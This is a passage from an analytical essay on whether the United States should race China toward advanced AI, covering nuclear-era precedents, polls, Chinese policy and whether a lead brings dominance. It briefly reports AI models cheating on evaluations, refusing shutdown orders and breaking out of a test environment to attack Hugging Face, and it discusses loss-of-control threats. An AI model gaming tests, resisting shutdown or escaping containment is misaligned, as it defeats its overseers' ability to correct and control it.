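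Critics of the race argument have interests too. Paul Triolo, who wrote the Cairo Review essay against chip controls, works for a consulting firm that advises companies doing business in China. Readers can question the motives of almost everyone in this debate, so motives can't settle whether China is racing or whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The Manhattan Project is the favorite precedent of people who want a national effort to build AGI. The fear behind it, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, was reasonable in 1939. German chemists had discovered fission a few months earlier, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt. If Germany had got the bomb first, American restraint would have been a disaster.

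The German army had decided by 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues continued with a modest reactor project. The Allies learned this only in November 1944, when an American intelligence team found German papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory that winter after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

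This history supports the case for racing when a government faces a capable enemy and can't see what that enemy is doing. It also supports the skeptics, because the fear turned out to be mistaken and the project continued after the reason for it was gone. A government that starts a race to AGI should therefore decide in advance what evidence about China would make it stop.

The Manhattan Project didn't produce a long lead. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Hatz summarizes the philosopher Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies got through the project's security. Ord concludes that AI developers can't safely postpone safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because rivals would stay close behind even if laboratories were as secure as Los Alamos.

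The missile gap gives the skeptics more support. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American officials and journalists warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviet force was much smaller. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The real number was four, and the United States was well ahead.

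Kennedy's government expanded the American missile force anyway. Many historians think Soviet inferiority was one reason Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had inside information, an interest in competition and a habit of exaggerating foreign threats.

But Khrushchev, as well as the interested parties, encouraged belief in the missile gap. He had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and nobody could prove otherwise before the satellite photographs. Current claims about AI are easier to check when they concern released models. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that when DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Anyone could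 download that model and test it. Outsiders can't inspect China's intentions or its unreleased models, and the missile gap is a useful warning mainly about those.

Both comparisons are also limited because they concern weapons. Hatz finds that scholars generally avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy. Two critics writing in Lawfare add that the competition has no finish line and that knowledge about AI quickly leaks to rivals. These leaks also weaken any plan that depends on keeping a long lead.

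### What polls show

Americans are uneasy about AI. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites a March 2026 Pew report in which 50 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a Gallup poll in which 71 percent opposed AI data centers in their area. Neither result shows what people would choose if caution might let China get ahead.

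The AI Policy Institute, a group that favors AI regulation, came closest to asking that in June 2024. The main surveys since then have mostly asked about speed or safety without mentioning China.

| Poll | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | US voters | Whether to take a careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and enemies, or move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75 percent of Democrats and of Republicans chose care |
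| Same survey | US voters | Whether to use the American lead to stop every country from building very powerful AI, or build it quickly to outpace China | 50 percent to stop it, 23 percent to outpace China |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Whether to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly even with fewer rules | 80 percent for rules, 9 percent for speed |
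| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64 percent said not until it is proven safe, or never |
| Reuters/Ipsos, autumn 2026 | US adults | Whether AI companies do enough to prevent serious harm to society | About three in four said no |

The two questions from 2024 show how much wording matters. In the first, caution also means keeping dangerous tools from America's enemies, so a voter who fears China can choose it without giving anything up. The second names China and describes a much more ambitious kind of caution. Support for caution fell to half, but only 23 percent chose to outpace China, and the rest chose neither. Because the second question made both changes at once, the survey can't show how much of the drop came from mentioning China.

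Gallup's question is fairer in one way, because each answer comes with a drawback. Gallup also ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to strengthen the United States in its competition with China, so the sponsor had little reason to want a result in favor of rules. But respondents could accept slower progress while assuming that the United States would still be ahead.

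The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its poll question mentions no drawback to waiting. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite the poll's 64 percent figure as evidence of broad support for a moratorium, and report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll confirmed it. Two of them work for the institute. The figure is good evidence that most Americans want proof of safety first, but it doesn't measure how many would still want to wait if they believed China was about to build superintelligence.

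A fair survey would ask half the sample about slowing AI development alone and the other half about slowing it together with China. Both questions would state the risk of an accident as clearly as the risk of Chinese dominance. If support for slowing down was much higher in the second group, the public would be accepting part of the race argument while still preferring an agreement to a race.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Even Ted Cruz, who had argued for the ban as a way to beat China, voted to remove it. Many senators cared more about child safety, musicians' rights and the powers of their states than about competition with China. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with America's adversaries.

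## Whether China is racing, and would go on if the United States slowed

Supporters of the race argument assume that China will keep going whatever the United States does, and nobody's motives can settle whether they are right. The claim that China is racing combines four questions:

- Is China trying to lead the world in AI?
- Is it trying to build superintelligence before anyone else?
- Do its leaders take loss of control seriously?
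- Would they hold back if the United States did?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't imply answering yes to the next. A government could want the world's largest AI industry but have no interest in superintelligence. It could also fear losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down while it was behind.

### A plan to put AI everywhere

China is plainly trying to lead in AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had become the main arena of global technological competition and a new one for rivalry among major powers. An American supporter of racing could have made the same claim. Cowhig (2026) translates much of Chen's article in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

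China's main AI policy, however, is to spread the technology through the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" initiative, launched in August 2025, covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Cowhig describes it as an umbrella strategy rather than a single funding program. The council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but it set no date for AGI or superintelligence.

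Chen lists an "application-oriented approach" among Xi Jinping's instructions on AI. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a cybersecurity conference in January 2026 that AI competition is a marathon with a blurred finish line. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Ma, 2026) reports Wu's view that the winner will be whoever spreads AI most efficiently, whether or not they make the breakthroughs. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Global Times likewise see China competing on cost, openness and distribution while the United States leads in capability.

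A policy of wide use does not rule out work at the frontier. The science part of AI Plus includes automated research and development, and some of the same tools could speed up research on AI itself. China may also have had little choice but to focus on progress away from the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes that focus among Chinese developers to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy. The most obvious constraint is the shortage of chips, and if that ended, developers might find the frontier more attractive.

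China's handling of Nvidia's H200 chips is hard to reconcile with a race to build superintelligence soon. Chinese officials held up imports after Washington had agreed to allow sales. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought the first country to build it would take everything, would want all the compute it could get. Holding out for domestic chips makes more sense in a competition that lasts for decades. The officials may have distrusted American hardware or wanted to bargain, but neither motive suggests that they were in much of a hurry.

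### What Chinese companies say they are building

Several leading Chinese companies say they want AGI or superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was "artificial superintelligence". He described three stages in which AI first learns from humans, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. That February, Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would add to that. For comparison, Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its 2025 financial year.

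DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, which might take two, five or ten years. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in Foreign Policy in 2026 that Liang and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the company Z.ai, have begun to speak publicly about AGI, and that both stress safety testing and responsible deployment.

Tang has gone further inside his company, telling employees in July 2026 that Z.ai would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, an effort he called the "Touch High Project", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI systems reach their decisions. At least one serious Chinese company is therefore working toward recursive self-improvement, which Amodei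 considers the most dangerous part of the technology and most wants to limit by law.

Wu's roadmap was partly a sales pitch for cloud services. Tang's message is better evidence, because he gave it to his own staff along with a schedule. Z.ai may be unable to meet that schedule, since the Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025 and it cannot legally buy advanced American chips.

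These companies may have different goals from their government. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, and AI Plus is consistent with that. But DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026) points out that Chinese companies study leaders' speeches for guidance and may benefit from following it. If Beijing objected to talk of superintelligence, the head of Alibaba would probably not have made it the theme of a keynote. American superintelligence projects also began in private companies, without orders from Washington.

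Chinese officials also react to what American companies build. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it, Mint reports. Z.ai said in August that it had matched Mythos. Beijing could also push companies to build superintelligence once an American company seemed close to it, as Aschenbrenner expected. The lack of a state project today is therefore weak evidence about what China would do after a visible American success.

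### What the army buys

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its contracts and requests for bids, which give outsiders a partial view of how it uses AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The PLA was buying software to analyze intelligence, predict when equipment would fail, and help drones and other vehicles navigate and recognize targets. A 2025 study for the same center by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were young private companies.

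Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. These figures don't show whether the assessments were right. Similarly, the tenders reveal more about what officers want than about which systems work.

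Chen has written about military AI twice in 2026. In April he called it a key front in the great powers' technological rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). In September he cited the American and Israeli war with Iran, in which he thought AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one on the battlefield (HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*). Trump justifies faster military adoption of AI by pointing to competitors, and Chen can now cite the results of that adoption, much as Herz's security dilemma would predict.

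This is good evidence that China is competing in military AI, but it reveals little about whether it is trying to build superintelligence. The contracts are for ordinary military tasks, but a secret project to build superintelligence would be unlikely to advertise for suppliers. The US-China commission found that the PLA wants Nvidia's most advanced chips, but this doesn't settle the question either, because planning and targeting software also needs good chips.

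### How Chinese officials write about loss of control

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were preparing for that risk before the American warnings of September 2026. Their most detailed public statements are in the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee, TC260, has issued an edition each September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

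In the framework's first edition, the committee listed among future risks an AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted by China Daily, called the change a "major leap" and said the framework should protect humanity's long-term survival, among other things. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also found growing Chinese concern about loss of control, along with concern about the abuse of open-source models.

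The committee released the third edition on September 14, 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). By then it saw some of the danger as present. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee says that AI is already beginning to improve itself recursively and urges vigilance over whether progress will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. The edition also discusses models that cheated on evaluations and refused orders to shut down, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary. An appendix on agents recommends giving each one its own identity and only the access it needs, having a person approve high-risk actions, and canceling its credentials when its work ends.

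The framework is guidance, and the committee still calls the promotion of AI innovation its first priority. But regulators have begun to issue binding rules for agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They required developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Officials are also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

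In the July 2026 speech that China Daily published as *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi said he wanted AI to be "always under human control" and called for better measures to "forestall loss of control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, evidently referring to restrictions such as the American chip controls. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and he did not propose a slower pace.

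Some of this vocabulary is ambiguous. Chinese officials have used "secure and controllable" since the mid-2010s for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off or spy through. When Xi applies the phrase to AI, he may partly mean that China, or the Communist Party, must control it. OhmyNews reports that the new framework counts supply cuts caused by foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, as the first edition did. But the passages about machines that copy themselves or improve recursively are not ambiguous in this way.

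Chen's September article, which suggests what worries the security services most, lists six risks: hostile propaganda, AI-powered cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign monopolies on technology, laws that lag behind events, and changes in warfare. In HK01's summary, none of the six is an AI escaping its makers' control. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concludes that he sees the danger mainly as a matter of political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. An intelligence chief would naturally write more about enemies than about accidents, so his list may not represent the whole leadership. His remedies also combine safety measures with efforts to catch up in technology. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants a platform to monitor AI risks, new laws, and more research on computing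 chips and software.

Chinese leaders therefore seem to regard loss of control as a real danger that standards, tests and state oversight can manage. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes their view similarly. It also quotes Brian Tse, head of the safety group Concordia AI, who finds that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

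Beijing sacrifices little by giving speeches and issuing guidance, so a better test is whether it would slow AI development. It has held its companies back before. Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators had approved it, even though Chinese companies were then far behind OpenAI. Regulators were mainly concerned about what chatbots might tell people, and they are not publicly known to have delayed a model because it might escape control.

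### If the United States slowed down

If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, an American slowdown would give it no new reason to race toward superintelligence. Chinese companies would probably keep pursuing AGI, but they might progress more slowly even if the government didn't order them to slow down, because they would have fewer new American models to distill. This effect would shrink as they approached the frontier and had to work out the next advances themselves.

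China might accept limits only after catching up. Engineers at top Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that their labs still trail American ones by months or more, and some consider an existential threat a distant concern. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests in the same report that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behavior because their models are more advanced. If so, Chinese developers might become more cautious once their own models behave the same way.

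China's record on nuclear tests fits this reading. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992, but China went on until July 1996 to develop smaller, more modern warheads. It then declared a moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. American restraint did not stop China while it was behind, but China joined once it had what it wanted, which was far short of parity with the American arsenal. With AI, however, there is no obvious point at which a country can decide it has enough.

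An American slowdown of a few months would use up much of the country's lead. Beijing might then be more willing to discuss limits, but it might also be tempted to take the lead itself. The view that China is trying to catch up is therefore compatible with a short American slowdown, but it makes a long, one-sided slowdown look risky.

Chinese state media give a third answer, that American calls to slow down are an attempt to contain China. CNA quotes a China Daily editorial that called the appeals by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The editorial compared their plan to a club whose members write the rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. It also quoted Li Yong, a trade researcher, who considers the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments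 have not given them an overwhelming edge.

Amodei's plan gives this reading some basis, since it combines a slower pace with tighter chip controls. The reading is also convenient for Chinese officials, who can dismiss the request without saying what they would do if American companies slowed down.

The Chinese foreign ministry did not dismiss the danger. On September 14 its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the American debate by criticizing "fearmongering". A day later he called on governments to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI would not get "out of control", and said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone (PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)). The Chinese government can believe both that the risk is real and that Americans are using it against China.

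Neither government has tested how the other would respond to a slowdown, so the claims that China would go on and that it would stop are both predictions. The pauses at American companies in 2026 were short and responded to particular incidents, so they gave China little restraint to match. In November, Trump told a summit in Shenzhen chaired by Xi that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of "superintelligence", by which he meant AI in general (The Daily Jagran (2026)).

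### Evidence that would separate the readings

Some facts would count heavily for or against each reading, and outsiders could observe several of them without access to secret deliberations.

| What to look for | What it would suggest | What outsiders know so far |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing gathers most of the country's best chips in one or two laboratories | A national bid for superintelligence | No such project is publicly known, and several companies compete |
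| Officials let companies buy every advanced foreign chip they can get | They expect a short race | They held up H200 imports |
| Regulators delay a strong Chinese model because it might escape control | They would give up speed for safety | The known delay in 2023 was mostly about content |
| Chinese developers slow down as they reach the frontier | Restraint follows parity | They still trail by months |
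| Beijing rejects a joint slowdown that would also ease chip controls | Containment was not its main objection | Washington has not publicly offered one |

The first two would be hard to interpret if Beijing hid its compute or expected Washington to cut off sales again, but the third would be easier. In May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks it could not reduce to an acceptable level. Its work on self-improving systems should show whether the company, or a regulator, is willing to act on that promise.

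The largest gap is what China would do if the United States slowed down first. In their public statements between July and September 2026, Xi and Guo asked for cooperation and criticized American restrictions, but neither said whether China would match an American slowdown. Chen's article did not mention the American proposals.

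## Whether being first would bring lasting dominance

If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate everyone else, rivals a few months behind might never recover, but they could still catch up if it gained only a richer economy and somewhat better weapons. Whether China would match an American slowdown therefore matters more if being first would bring dominance.

For a lead of months to become dominance, four things have to happen:

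1. AI progress speeds up, so that a few months separate very different levels of ability.
2. The lead widens because rivals can't close it by copying, stealing or inventing.
3. The leader turns its advantage into weapons or economic power before rivals can respond.
4. The leader is willing to use that power against them.

### How months could become a large gap

Epoch AI found that American AI systems were seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average. If the best systems doubled in ability every year by some agreed measure, a lead of that size would make American systems about 1.5 times as capable as Chinese ones. If AI took over research and cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make them 128 times as capable. The doubling times are invented, but the comparison shows why the race argument depends so much on an intelligence explosion.

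Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance in AI ability would be decisive. Very advanced AI might let a country dominate rivals that have only today's systems, but perhaps not rivals whose systems are only slightly behind its own. The leader may need a large lead, such as being at level 30 in ability while everyone else is at level 15. A lead that large is hard to achieve if each improvement takes more compute and data than the last, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. It is easier to achieve if AI finds better algorithms that help it find still better ones, though nobody knows how soon those gains would also start to shrink.

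The leader then has to turn better AI into weapons. Suppose the factories for a new kind of drone take two years to build. A rival that steals the design after seven months and builds just as fast will have its own drones seven months after the leader. It may also see the factories going up and start work on a countermeasure before the first drone flies. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon adds that an army needs thousands of small decisions to put a new idea into use, made by people who have conflicting aims and don't share everything they know.

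### Submarines, missile defense and what nobody can foresee

Fearon's main argument concerns nuclear weapons, which let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its warheads make an invasion too dangerous. He argues that in a confrontation between nuclear powers, the side that cares more about the outcome can win by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, even if its army is weaker.

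AI would end this situation only if it let a country destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make both possible. A navy has to combine faint signals from many sensors to find a submarine, and AI is good at finding patterns in noisy data. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think AI could make submarines and missiles much easier to locate.

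Fearon replies that a disarming strike requires thousands of things to go right at once, and nobody can rehearse it. Simple arithmetic supports him. If an attacker has to destroy 50 submarines, launchers and bombers, and each attack has an independent 95 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying all 50 is only about 8 percent. At 99 percent, the figure rises to 61 percent, which still leaves a 39 percent chance that at least one survives. In reality the chances would be linked, because one software fault could ruin the whole strike and one breakthrough in sensing could expose every submarine.

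Fearon also expects the threatened country to respond, and many of his countermeasures don't need advanced AI.

| What advanced AI might do | Fearon's countermeasures | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines and mobile launchers | Decoys, hidden stocks of weapons, submarines in large lakes | The country may not have time to deploy them |
| Take over the networks that control nuclear weapons | Cut the networks off from outside systems, use printed code tables | The AI could deceive or blackmail the people who run them |
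| Shoot down incoming missiles | Missiles that change course unpredictably, in large numbers and with decoys | Both sides build more weapons |
| Stop every missile | Smuggle in small nuclear bombs, release underwater drones near ports | A hidden bomb could go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands |

These answers address threats that people have already imagined. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and 12 years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. A superintelligence might discover something equally unexpected. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

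He compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he writes, it would be rational to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing for that power would make little sense, because people couldn't trust even their own government with it. This is a good objection to racing, but it doesn't make an unforeseen discovery less likely.

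A president with such a discovery would still have to risk American cities on an AI's assurance that an untested attack would work. The less certain researchers are that the AI is aligned, the less reason the president has to trust that assurance.

Fearon's argument is weaker over short periods. He accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's nuclear forces more likely to succeed, and new submarines take years to build. He thinks a leader is unlikely to plan such an attack, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons to protect them. Fearon expects AI to matter in ordinary wars, and suggests that better targeting could help China early in an attack on Taiwan.

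### Theft, copying and published weights

A leader also has to keep rivals from taking its technology. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies are generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out the most capable foreign spies. A few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them even to level four.

A stolen model is less useful to a country with fewer chips. Just Security cites a 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States controlled about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent. On those figures, China could run about a fifth as many copies of a stolen model as the United States could. That is a serious handicap, but the theft would still end the American monopoly, and China's submarines and decoys could deter an attack even if its AI were weaker than America's.

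Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, as Chinese laboratories have done, a technique called distillation. A company could prevent that by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

Published weights spread abilities even further because a developer can't take them back, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. *Build an American Third-Path for AI* reports that the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

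In their investigation of Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee conclude that Americans can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's September 2026 report that Z.ai's newest model could write complete programs for cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months and falls within the British institute's range. The greater change is that anyone can download Z.ai's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

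China may stop publishing its best models. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on them.

### What the winner would do next

The writer Gwern asks supporters of racing to explain what they would do after winning. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he supposes that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. Xi then declares an emergency and starts a national program, now knowing that AGI is possible. Gwern lists some of the things Washington could do with its year:

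- Hack Chinese AI projects as much as it can without starting a nuclear war.
- Ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China.
- Share or license the technology to China in exchange for restraint.
- Do nothing, and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth before China catches up.

He doubts that any American government would carry out the first two, and the last would mean giving up the monopoly. A rival that thinks its survival depends on AGI won't abandon its project because it came second. The winner would therefore have to buy off or coerce its rivals to remain the only country with AGI, and at least one of those rivals has nuclear weapons. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND warns that a country with AGI might launch preventive attacks to preserve its advantage.

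The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. The mathematician John von Neumann favored striking the Soviet Union first, but President Harry Truman never ordered an attack. The bomb helped end World War II, but it didn't give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

Supporters of racing have two answers. Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits once the United States was clearly winning, which is Gwern's third option. The offer might work if the American advantage were overwhelming, but China would have good reason to refuse if it expected to catch up within a year. The other answer is that the winner doesn't need a monopoly. It could use a lead of some months to improve alignment and defend its networks, as Amodei wants, and then accept that others will follow. This goal is much more modest than a monopoly and justifies much less risk.

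China might not try to be first. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let the United States do the expensive pioneering, steal or copy the results, and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

### Inventing AI and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have usually gained power from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, by spreading them through their economies. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, then one of the most advanced industries. Ding attributes America's rise in the same period more to the many engineers and factories that learned to use machine tools and interchangeable parts than to leadership in such an industry.

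The military version of this argument is that a better model is useless until soldiers have it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief claims that the Pentagon can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model. If that is typical, a seven-month lead in models could disappear before troops benefit from it. Hegseth's 30-day rule is meant to remove this delay, though it means less testing.

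Past technologies may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread if AI can do most of the work of adopting it. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an AI system could rewrite a company's software and train its staff. A country with enough of these systems could turn an invention into economic growth unusually fast. It would still have to build power plants and machines, and persuade regulators and customers.

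American companies make the most capable models, but the House committees' report of November 2026 shows that many American customers already use Chinese ones. Airbnb, for example, runs an assistant based on Alibaba's models that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The main numbers on the spread of Chinese models measure different things.

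| Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| American traffic on OpenRouter, August 2026, from the committees | 60 percent went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese | Leaves out models that companies run on their own machines |
| American companies' traffic on OpenRouter, July 2026 | About 60 percent went to Chinese models | Customers who use OpenRouter compare prices more than most |
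| Downloads from Hugging Face, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1 percent came from Chinese developers and 15.8 percent from American ones | A download isn't the same as regular use |
| Downloads from Hugging Face over another year | 41 percent were of Chinese models | The same |

The July figure comes from eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), which also cites an estimate that the share was below 10 percent a year earlier. The download figures come from Quartz. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts the Chinese share of "global AI workloads" at 30 percent by the end of 2025, up from 1 percent a year earlier. OpenRouter found almost the same rise among its own customers, so his figure may describe only those customers rather than global use.

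The committees warn that OpenRouter's data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. But the data also leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and nobody has shown which omission is larger.

A model's share of traffic also differs from its share of spending. If American models usually cost 30 times as much per token, the highest ratio the committees found, open-weight models with 60 percent of the traffic would receive less than 5 percent of the spending. At a ratio of ten, they would receive about 13 percent. Some of that would go to American firms that host the models, and the committees found that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing.

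The evidence for lasting dependence is mixed. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support, and some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate terms. But a company that already has a model's weights can keep using them, and Beijing can't switch them off. Anysphere told the committees that it was considering moving Cursor, its coding product, off Chinese models (Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*). The committees call the three companies they studied "illustrative, not exhaustive", so evidence about them can't show how hard switching would be for the rest of the economy.

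The findings are evidence against the idea that the country with the best models automatically wins everything else. They are also poor evidence that China will dominate by giving models away, because American customers chose those models for their price and could switch to a cheaper or better one.

### Which assumptions matter most

If each of the four steps has a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of dominance is about 24 percent, which is high enough to justify serious precautions. At 40 percent for each step, the chance falls below 3 percent.

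The case for lasting dominance depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is a fast intelligence explosion, which would make every later step easier by widening the lead, speeding up weapons development and leaving rivals less time to copy. This assumption has some support, because AI was already doing more of the research on its own successors in 2026, but nobody has yet seen progress anywhere near the speed it requires. The second is that the leader could overcome or safely ignore its rivals' nuclear weapons. No comparable evidence supports this assumption, and Fearon gives good reasons to doubt it. If it is wrong, the leader might still become much richer and dominate weaker countries, but it couldn't safely dictate to China or the United States.

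If being first brings only a small advantage, the case is weak both for taking large risks to get there and for panicking about coming second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without a decisive advantage, the winner couldn't dominate all the losers together, and the losers could catch up. An American who doubts that superintelligence would let the United States rule the world should also doubt that it would let China do so.

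Governments may not reason this way, and Mueller stresses that a mistaken belief about AGI could be enough to start a preventive war.

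## Whether racing is rational if both sides could lose control

A country that expects a large reward for being first may still do better by holding back if racing could destroy the winner along with the loser. The inequality in the case for racing treats China's behavior as fixed, but the United States and China each have to choose based on what they expect the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, can show when racing is rational for both.

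### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing usually assume, both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses nuclear weapons as an example. Building a bomb costs 1, and a country with the only bomb can take 2 from its rival. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second country B's.

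| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't build | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
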